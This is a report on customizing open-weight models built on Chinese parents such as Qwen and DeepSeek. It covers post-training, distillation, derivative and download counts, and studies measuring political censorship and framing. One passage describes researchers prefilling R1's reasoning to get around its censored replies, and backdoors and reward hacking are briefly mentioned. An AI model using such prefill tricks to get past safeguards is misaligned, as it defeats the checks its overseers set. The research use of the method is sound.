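# Building Customized Open-Weight Models on Chinese Base Models: Inherited Values and Remaining Alternatives

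## What does a developer take over when building on someone else's open model?

The maker of an open-weight language model has published the model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download, run and modify these *open weights*. Makers usually keep the training data private, and this is becoming more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

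Companies, public bodies and hobbyists use open weights to build their own models, such as a legal assistant or a chatbot for a regional language. The released model is the *parent model*, and a model built from it is a *derivative*. Many popular parent models now come from Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

Besides adding a new skill, some of these developers want to change what the model refuses, recommends, defends or treats as normal, so that it suits a chosen community or purpose. This is *value customization*. The parent model already has habits of this kind from its training when the developer downloads it.

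### How a model acquires its behaviour

In the first stage, pretraining, software runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. DeepSeek, which describes its methods at length in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The result is a *pretrained checkpoint*, which contains most of the final model's knowledge of languages, facts and code but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions instead of an answer.

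*Post-training* turns the checkpoint into an assistant, or *chat model*, often with the label "Instruct". It normally has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and train the network to predict those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning dispenses with the fixed answer. The model generates several attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's variant the model produces a group of answers to each question, 16 in the case of R1, and the software compares every answer with its siblings:

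$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, while a penalty term discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. For other tasks, someone has to decide what a good answer is. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by its own V3 model, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. The people who write such guidelines influence what the finished model will decline to discuss.

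Post-training is more affordable than pretraining. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1, its precursor R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data at $294,000, excluding the pretraining of V3. A developer with a modest budget may therefore be able to redo some post-training, but will almost always rely on someone else's pretraining.

### Routes from a parent to a derivative

The most direct way to build on an open model is *fine-tuning*, which means training the released weights further on new data. In full fine-tuning, every parameter may change. Training an adapter, usually LoRA, needs fewer resources. LoRA freezes each parent weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. Because the parent's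 weights don't change, deleting the adapter restores the parent model.

Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more compatible ones, or quantize a model by storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory. Quantization isn't meant to teach the model anything. Model makers now do some quantization themselves. The page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* lists it as the fifth stage of production, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, tool use and conversation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* documents a layer of intermediaries that has grown up around this work, between the laboratories that pretrain models and the people who use the result.

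In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. The student starts with the weights of its own parent model and receives none of the teacher's, so anything it picks up from the teacher must be present in those answers.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Engineers use "base model" in two senses, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions about where a behaviour came from. In the narrow sense, it is the pretrained checkpoint. In the loose sense, it is any parent model, post-trained or not. One DeepSeek paper uses both. It calls V3-Base the base model and the post-trained V3 the instructed model, but its column headed "Base Model" includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* refers to "the base R1 model", although R1 had been through several rounds of post-training. *R1dacted*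 (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) likewise describes R1's censorship as embedded in "the base model". Hugging Face's metadata has a "base_model" field that follows the loose sense, and Unsloth, which repackages models, fills it in with a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned. Someone who reads these loose uses in the narrow sense will attribute to pretraining habits that a developer may have added afterwards. Using "parent model" for the loose sense and "pretrained checkpoint" for the narrow one avoids this confusion.

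Even a checkpoint labelled "base" may have absorbed some assistant behaviour. DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, measured how strongly seven model families favour some countries over others, before and after post-training. The "base" release of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, showed a spread of 19.9 percentage points between countries, while the other six showed spreads of 2.4 to 8.9. Post-training narrowed the spread in GLM and widened it in every other family. This pattern is consistent with the GLM checkpoint having already seen instruction data, but they could not establish that from the release. There is a similar doubt about Qwen2.5-72B. *Are Fake Citations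 a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares responses to a neutral prompt with responses to one that signals that citations are expected. With the second prompt, the measured rate fell in three pretrained checkpoints but rose in Qwen's from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it does in post-trained models. These impurities matter because comparing a checkpoint with its chat model is the main way to find out where values arise.

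### What researchers measure when they measure values

Researchers infer a model's values from patterns in its responses to prompts, because nobody can identify those values by inspecting the weights. They look at several kinds of pattern, which are not always consistent with each other.

Refusals are the easiest of these to count, but a raw count is misleading because all commercial models refuse some requests. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, since many of those prompts asked for something harmful. They therefore kept only the prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as unsafe, about 10,030 in total. From here on, *political censorship* likewise means a refusal or stock official answer to a political question that models from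 other countries answer.

Stock answers belong in that definition because refusals are the smaller part of the problem. When asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 produced a paragraph on Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and on the certainty of reunification. The problem here is framing, which covers the facts an answer includes, whose vocabulary it uses, and whether it presents a dispute as settled. In the collection Naseh and colleagues assembled, 97.3% of the censored answers were of this type. A test that detects only apologies would have missed nearly all of them. Framing is harder to score than refusal, and researchers commonly use another language model to score it, whose own biases may affect the result.

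Other tests force a choice between parties. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down. The first pleads a navigation error and the second calls the incursion deliberate. The model must answer which country acted more justifiably, and separately which acted less justifiably. The score is

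$$\log P(A) - \log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answer letters, averaged over both orders of naming the countries. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, and +3 about 20 to 1. A real preference should reverse the chosen letter when the question reverses, and the analysis rests on the 31 scenarios in which this happened reliably.

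The design controls for position and wording, but it cannot show that a model would take sides without being forced to. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, lets the model answer that both sides are equal. It reports that swapping the participants sometimes changed a model's judgement sharply, and that instructions to be unbiased often, though not consistently, produced more even results, so a single score from one phrasing deserves little trust.

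Survey methods test the model with questions from public opinion polls, so its answers can be compared with those of real national or demographic groups. However, few users ever type questions in this format into a chatbot.

The least visible values are defaults in work that has nothing to do with politics. If a programmer asks for a sample customer database, for example, the code has to use some format for names, some currency and some list of countries. Researchers can test for such defaults by changing a detail that should make no difference, such as who the customer is, and comparing the quality or content of the code. All these tests also apply to Western models, which carry their own makers' preferences.

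### One lineage: DeepSeek-V3, R1 and their descendants

DeepSeek's models illustrate most of the routes. The company released V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in December 2024, and built the reasoning model R1 on its pretrained checkpoint, V3-Base. R1 inherited its parameters from V3-Base, but it also got some of its behavior from V3's chat model through text. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, had V3 rewrite some of the reasoning examples, and had it rank the answers used to train the helpfulness reward.

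Perplexity, an American search company, then post-trained the finished R1 into R1 1776, with the stated purpose of removing Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. They then needed accurate answers to train on, and the company has not disclosed exactly where those came from. R1 1776 is a straightforward example of value customization, and it shows that the replacement values also come from a particular source.

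DeepSeek itself made a second set of derived models by distillation. It fine-tuned six smaller models from other makers on 804,745 samples. Three quarters of these were mathematics and code, and 22% were general material such as writing and factual questions. Calling the models "distilled from R1" is slightly loose, because the reasoning samples came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1 and the general ones came partly from V3's old fine-tuning data. DeepSeek later gave R1 a further round of reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it trained the six smaller models only on the samples.

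| Model | Source of its weights | What its maker then trained it on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reasoning and general samples, then reinforcement learning |
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | Answers to prompts that R1 had censored |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 checkpoints, two of them specialized in mathematics | The roughly 800,000 samples |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | The same samples |
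| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | The same samples |

The two branches test different things because R1 1776 has R1's weights and new training text, while the distilled models have another developer's weights and text from R1's development. On prompts that R1 censors, Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 censored none of its answers and no distilled model censored more than 0.3%, though these figures come from one set of prompts.

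Lineages like this also make it harder to count who depends on whom. In some of its analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* follows each model's documented parent back to the root of the family tree and credits the download there. By that rule, a distilled Qwen counts for Alibaba if its page lists Qwen as the parent, and for DeepSeek if its page lists no parent.

### Knowledge, tokenizer and licence

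A developer who builds on an open model inherits more than its values. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five inheritances: knowledge, the tokenizer, cultural defaults and opinions, hidden contents such as memorized data or backdoors, and the licence. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Câmara declares a conflict of interest as the founder of a company that develops language models, but several of his points are easy to check.

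- **Knowledge:** a derivative knows roughly what its parent knew, because fine-tuning adds new facts slowly and, in research that Câmara cites, increases the number of invented ones.
- **Tokenizer:** the scheme that cuts text into tokens comes with the weights, and on the same articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights Câmara found that Qwen 2.5's needs 5.15 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, but only 0.90 times as many for Chinese.
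- **Licence:** the parent's terms travel too, so that DeepSeek's model card, as reposted by AlphaNeural, places R1 under the permissive MIT licence but traces the distilled models back to weights under Apache 2.0 (Qwen) and Meta's own licence (Llama).

Câmara's more contentious claim is that a model's opinions come from its mix of pretraining data, in which case a developer could do little about them afterwards. But Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical preferences arise mainly in post-training, which a developer can at least hope to redo.

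A developer who wants a model with values of their own choosing faces two separate questions. The first is which of the parent model's habits a derivative keeps after fine-tuning, an adapter or distillation, and whether the developer would notice them. The second is how many different parents are available, especially among *frontier-class weights*, open weights whose general capability is within some months of the best closed models. If retraining removed every unwanted habit, a developer could work from a single parent without much concern for its values. Otherwise, the range of available parents limits the range of values that derivatives can have.

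## How much open-weight customization rests on Chinese models, and why?

In February 2026, about 70% of new derivatives of the leading open language models were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) calculated both figures from public Hugging Face data.

### Counting derivatives

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models that laboratories in the United States, China and Europe have released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. They count a derivative if its "base_model" tag names a parent on their list and it has had more than five downloads, but exclude copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. They classify each parent by where the organization that released it has its headquarters, so they count R1-Distill-Llama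 70B as Chinese, although Meta pretrained its weights.

The lead has changed twice in this series. European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Most new derivatives now appear to have a Chinese parent, usually a Qwen model. Subtracting Qwen's 69% from China's 70% does not give a reliable share for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese laboratories, because the two percentages come from separate charts, and Lambert and Brand do not state which organizations make up the total in the company chart. If it covers only the best-known ones, Qwen's share of all derivatives is somewhat lower than 69%. That figure is also for February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5,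 which may have been an unusually good month for Qwen. For May 2025 to March 2026 as a whole, they put Qwen's share at 40% or more and slowly growing.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found a similar share, with 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The agreement is only moderately reassuring because both teams relied on the same site.

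An August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives more recent counts of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's count is 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times Llama's alone, which puts those at about 58,000 and 32,000. Qwen is therefore only slightly ahead of Google and Meta combined, a much smaller lead than the monthly shares suggest. One reason is that these counts include all uploads to date, including those from the years when Llama was the usual choice. Which models are counted probably matters too, since nearly half of Meta's derivatives come from models other than Llama, and some of those models are unlikely to be on a list of language models released since ChatGPT.

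The number of Qwen derivative repositories grew by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. That is roughly 40,000 new repositories, or at least a quarter of all Qwen derivatives.

Other counts for Qwen are larger. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 models when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that such a figure can include quantized copies and merges, so it is a poor measure of how many people have retrained a Qwen model.

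### Downloads and everyday use

In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million, about four fifths of the Chinese total, compared with 476 million for Llama.

China accounts for 56% of downloads in these figures, but other studies give much lower shares. According to The Decoder, Stanford's analysis attributed 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. Hugging Face put China's share at 41% for the year before its March report. The studies cover different periods and divide by different totals. Lambert and Brand's total includes only downloads of the models they track. Across all of Hugging Face, about half of downloads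 go to models from individuals or groups without a clear nationality, which lowers every country's share.

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Qwen had reached 3 billion downloads, but they disagree about what the number covers. Rai describes it as the total for the past six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms and gives about 2.045 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026. The second description is more plausible because it explains why Alibaba's number is so much higher than Hugging Face's. Over the same months Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face and Meta's had 227 million, so Qwen led Google there by about five to one and Meta by about nine to one.

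Chinese laboratories also lead in everyday use, though with different models. OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models took six of the top nine places in the week to 22 November 2026, with 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed. DeepSeek's models were first and second. Rankings by use are a poor guide to which models people customize. Qwen is by far the most common parent of customized models, but it was absent from the top five that Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* lists for the week to 11 October.

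### The lead depends on the size of the model

Qwen is strongest among small models. In Lambert and Brand's data it has 44% of the downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and models of that size account for about three quarters of all tracked downloads. Above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has 47%. Their lists of the most-downloaded models in each size class, from 23 May 2026, give a more detailed picture:

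| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Chinese models in the top ten | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) | 4 | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (207 million) | 7 | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152 million) | 4 | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (68 million) | 5 | 4 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (22 million) | 5 | 3 |
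| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (38 million) | 5 | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (25 million) | 8 | 1 |

The column of Chinese models includes two that DeepSeek distilled into other makers' weights, one into Qwen and one into Llama. Lifetime download totals favour older models, which helps explain why Llama still ranks so high. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released only in 2025, already has almost as many downloads as the other nine models in its class combined.

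To compare models of different ages, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric:

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads model $m$ has had $t$ days after its release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the number the tenth-placed model in the same size class $b$ had at the same age. A score of 1 means the model is level with the tenth-placed one. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 a week after release and 20.3 after 180 days. NVIDIA's similarly sized Nemotron 3 Super scored 17.0 after a week and 11.0 after 60 days. The Qwen3.5 model of similar size scored 7.4 after a week and 6.7 after 60 days.

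So mid-sized American models can still become popular quickly, but the Chinese GLM-5 also scored high, reaching 20.2 in the largest class after 30 days. The metric measures downloads rather than derivatives. Fine-tuning a model with 120 billion parameters costs far more than fine-tuning one with 4 billion, and many people who download gpt-oss-120b may only want to run it.

### What the counts leave out

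A company can fine-tune a Qwen model on its own servers and sell access to the result without publishing the weights, in which case no derivative appears on Hugging Face. If the company downloads the base model once and copies it internally, it adds only one download to the count, however many customers it has. Perplexity's R1 1776 can be identified as a commercial model built on a Chinese model because Perplexity chose to publish the weights and say where they came from.

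The share of customization that public counts miss could be large. The American company Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, and Hugging Face noted in March 2026 that every model it offered had open weights. Tinker reportedly brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open*. Its customers don't have to upload the models they make, and public counts don't show which base models they prefer.

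Download figures have the opposite problem, since they include a lot of automated activity. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests certain files, so one automated test that runs every night can produce hundreds. Developers tend to use small models for such tests, which inflates Qwen's numbers most in the size classes where its lead is greatest. Lambert and Brand removed anomalous spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from August onwards, which may exaggerate the growth since then. They argue that the overall picture is sound because downloads correlate strongly with the other evidence of use. That is reasonable for the balance between China and the United States, but less so for the size of Qwen's lead, because its models rank so differently on OpenRouter.

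Automated traffic affects derivative counts less, but these counts depend on what uploaders write in the tag. Some leave it empty, and others name an intermediate copy. Constellation Research quotes figures that rank Unsloth's repackaged models as the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. If a developer fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names Unsloth as the parent, Lambert and Brand's count leaves out the new model unless that copy is on their list. Many of Unsloth's copies are of Qwen models, so these omissions could make Qwen's share look too low, but Unsloth also repackages models that compete with Qwen.

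The counts also give every derivative equal weight, whether it is a student's experiment or an assistant with a million users. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and Lambert and Brand's threshold admits a model with six downloads.

The most important omission for value customization is that neither Lambert and Brand nor Hugging Face separates derivatives by purpose, so a mathematics tutor and a chatbot with a religious or political outlook each count once. People who make role-play or "uncensored" models may well choose different parent models from people who make coding tools, and no data series tracks them separately. The 70% is the best available estimate of how often developers start from a Chinese model, but it could be too high or too low for developers who want to change a model's values.

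### Why developers choose Chinese parents

Developers choose Chinese models partly for their quality. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, after the release of DeepSeek-V3. Stanford's researchers later found 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ahead of the top open American model on the same site. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), which summarizes an assessment by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, described the strongest open models as still "overwhelmingly Chinese" in September 2026. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who can choose any open model take the best one.

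But top-end performance doesn't explain Qwen's position. Its rise as a base for other models began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before any Chinese model led on Arena. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI make some of the most capable Chinese models, yet Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the adoption of their models as "actually quite limited".

Alibaba offers a wide choice of model sizes, which these laboratories mostly do not. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models. A developer can test a training recipe on a version with 0.6 billion parameters, which runs on very modest hardware, and repeat it on a larger one if it works. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in total, as many as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. Most people who customize a model have limited budgets,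 so they choose among small models, and the Chinese and American systems that top leaderboards are irrelevant to them.

Frequent releases also help. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, and makers who stop updating their models soon fall behind. Alibaba released Qwen2.5, Qwen3, an update to Qwen3, and Qwen3.5 between September 2024 and February 2026. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, but few open models since, and its share of new derivatives has stayed near 10%.

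Licences explain less of the preference for Chinese models than they once did. Lambert and Brand attribute some of Llama 3's earlier success to its permissive terms, and Chinese laboratories then made their own terms more generous. Tencent, for instance, replaced its own restrictive licence for Hy3 with Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Moonshot AI chose stricter terms for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026. Assodigitale describes the K3 licence as non-commercial and reports that anyone who wants to sell access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, needs an agreement with Moonshot. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as a modified MIT licence with conditions only for large commercial deployments. Either way, a business has to check the terms before building on Kimi K3. European models can have similar conditions, such as Mistral Medium 3.5's modified MIT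 licence, which treats companies differently according to their revenue.

The low prices of Chinese models explain why developers send requests to them better than why developers customize them. AI Central reports that in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This gap is a strong reason to send requests to DeepSeek, but apparently not the only one, since DeepSeek kept its lead on OpenRouter after raising prices in August. A developer who customizes a model can download the weights without paying the maker, whether that is Alibaba or Google. The main costs are then hardware and training time, which depend mostly on the model's size.

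On the supply side, the Chinese government has promoted open-source AI in its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026, as @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) notes in its account of Mozilla's report. Competition has also encouraged open releases. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but after DeepSeek's success the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Open weights also suit foreign customers who distrust Chinese online services. @IT describes firms that ban their staff from using such services but run the same models on their own machines.

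Finally, developers choose these models partly out of habit. A popular base model comes with debugged training code and published results that newcomers can compare with their own. Each new derivative adds to both, making the same base model more convenient for the next developer. Hugging Face's August report calls Qwen "part of the default workflow" for people deciding what to fine-tune. Many of them may never have compared it closely with the alternatives, let alone examined its values.

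Developers have switched base models quickly before. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's share peaked eight months later. Qwen's lead has already lasted longer than either of theirs. At the start of 2026, Interconnects wrote that overtaking Qwen within the year looked impossible, although it described openings for American models in particular size classes.

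## What political and cultural values have been measured in Chinese open models?

A model can avoid a political question by refusing it, leaving out the facts that matter, or giving a full answer with an official slant. Many tests detect only one of these, so two studies of the same Chinese model can report very different amounts of censorship. Reported censorship in DeepSeek's R1 ranges from 13% to nearly 100% in tests that used the same language and took topics from the same archive of censored articles.

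### R1 and the prompts it censors

The higher figure comes from Naseh and colleagues. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were preserved by China Digital Times, an independent bilingual news organization. They drew 96 topics from these articles, including Taiwan, Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on the topics, and the team searched two large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for questions that people had asked. They kept only the harmless questions that R1 censored. About 90% of the final 10,030 prompts came from Twitter and Reddit.

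The prompt set includes only questions that R1 censored when asked in English, so R1's censorship rate on it in English is necessarily 100%. This rate doesn't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general.

A second test avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, 2,880 in all, and the team counted all of R1's responses. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% on 86 topics. The lowest rates were 76.7% for the Dalai Lama and 66.7% for the Great Leap Forward. These high rates apply only to subjects that Chinese censors already treat as sensitive, and the test included no Western model for comparison.

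Refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers in the larger set. They were more common for questions that GPT-4o wrote (7.8%) than for questions from Twitter (1.0%), so a test with only machine-written questions would overstate how often R1 refuses real users.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step in both kinds of censored reply. The researchers then started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated them if R1 didn't continue. R1 then reasoned and gave a full answer to 97.86% of the prompts, so it apparently has much of the information that its stock answers leave out.

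The team also had GPT-4o translate the prompts. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These rates can't be compared with English, because the set included only prompts that R1 had censored in English. The differences among the three translations show that a developer who tests R1 in one language can't assume the same result in another. Refusals almost disappeared in Chinese, making up only 0.02% of the censored answers.

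DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of the same prompts, far fewer than R1, giving stock answers to 12.9% and refusing 0.5%. Most of the refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The comparison favours V3 because the researchers had selected the prompts for R1's behaviour. Still, selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given R1's results on the unselected questions, so developers can't treat one laboratory's models as interchangeable.

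### A much lower figure for the same model

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara also took the topics for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) from China Digital Times. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own online service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 of these topics as social issues. The service blocked four requests with an error message and returned a blank reply to eight others (1.9% in total). In another 72 cases (11.1%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the key words from the prompt.

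The two measures add up to 13%, compared with 99.6% for the Chinese version of the R1dacted prompts. Part of the difference comes from selection, since Qiu and colleagues kept topics that R1 handled normally. The open wording of their request may also have mattered. The definitions also differ. R1's stock paragraph on Taiwan contains the key word "Taiwan", so Qiu and colleagues' test would count it as a relevant answer, while Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. The keyword test can detect when an answer omits the subject, but it can rarely detect differences in framing.

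Another comparison in the audit partly makes up for this. Qiu and colleagues fed R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given, and looked for words that R1's actual answer had dropped or added. R1 tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization, and occasionally added phrases typical of state propaganda. The method may understate the slant because it treats V3 as neutral, and V3 also gives stock official answers.

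Because the requests went through DeepSeek's service, the four blocked ones may reflect a filter on the company's servers. A developer who downloads the weights and runs R1 privately would not inherit that filter.

### Chinese and American models on the same questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, asking each model 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times each. The questions covered subjects including protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities, national leaders and Taiwan.

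When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

They measured accuracy separately. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22% for DeepSeek, 8.3% for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and 6% to 10% for the American models. On accuracy alone, BaiChuan would look no worse than GPT-4, although it refused more questions than any other model.

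Some failures are omissions, such as an account of Chinese internet controls that doesn't mention the Great Firewall. Others are fabrications, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who knows nothing about Liu would have no reason to doubt this description, while a refusal would at least show that information is missing.

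Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions from the same set. This counts against explanations such as weaker technology or a general preference for short answers. All models refused more in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than country of origin. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu do not claim that it proves a cause.

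The study's age is a bigger limitation for this report. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot date from the same year. Only DeepSeek is from 2025. DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is also hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' Chinese data, which contain almost no refusals. The two teams used different questions and may have accessed the model in different ways.

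Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 more recent models on a single subject, the status of Taiwan. The test consists of ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Traditional Chinese and in English. An answer passes if it has no official Beijing phrases, doesn't evade the question, and acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China. Here are some of the results from February 2026:

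| Model | Passes in Chinese | Passes in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (US) | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 (US) | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 (China) | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat (China) | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (China) | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max (China) | 0 | 0 |

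Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the standard for passing reflects a position in the dispute over Taiwan's status. A model that only describes that status as contested may fail, so the scores measure agreement with one view more than neutrality. The single score also combines refusal and framing, since Qwen3 Max's failures included both server error messages and claims that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

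Ko argues that Chinese models do worse in English because their makers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners, but the evidence for this is weak. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 the difference is one question out of ten, and MiniMax M2 did better in English. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), and an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. The scores do show that the maker's nationality is an imperfect guide to how a model performs. Mistral's model did worse than MiniMax's in both languages, and Grok 3 tied with it.

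American models' answers can also change with the language. GPT-4o and two Claude models each passed two fewer questions in Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result from researchers who asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. Raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English one in 68.8% of cases.

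### Qwen models refuse less and slant more

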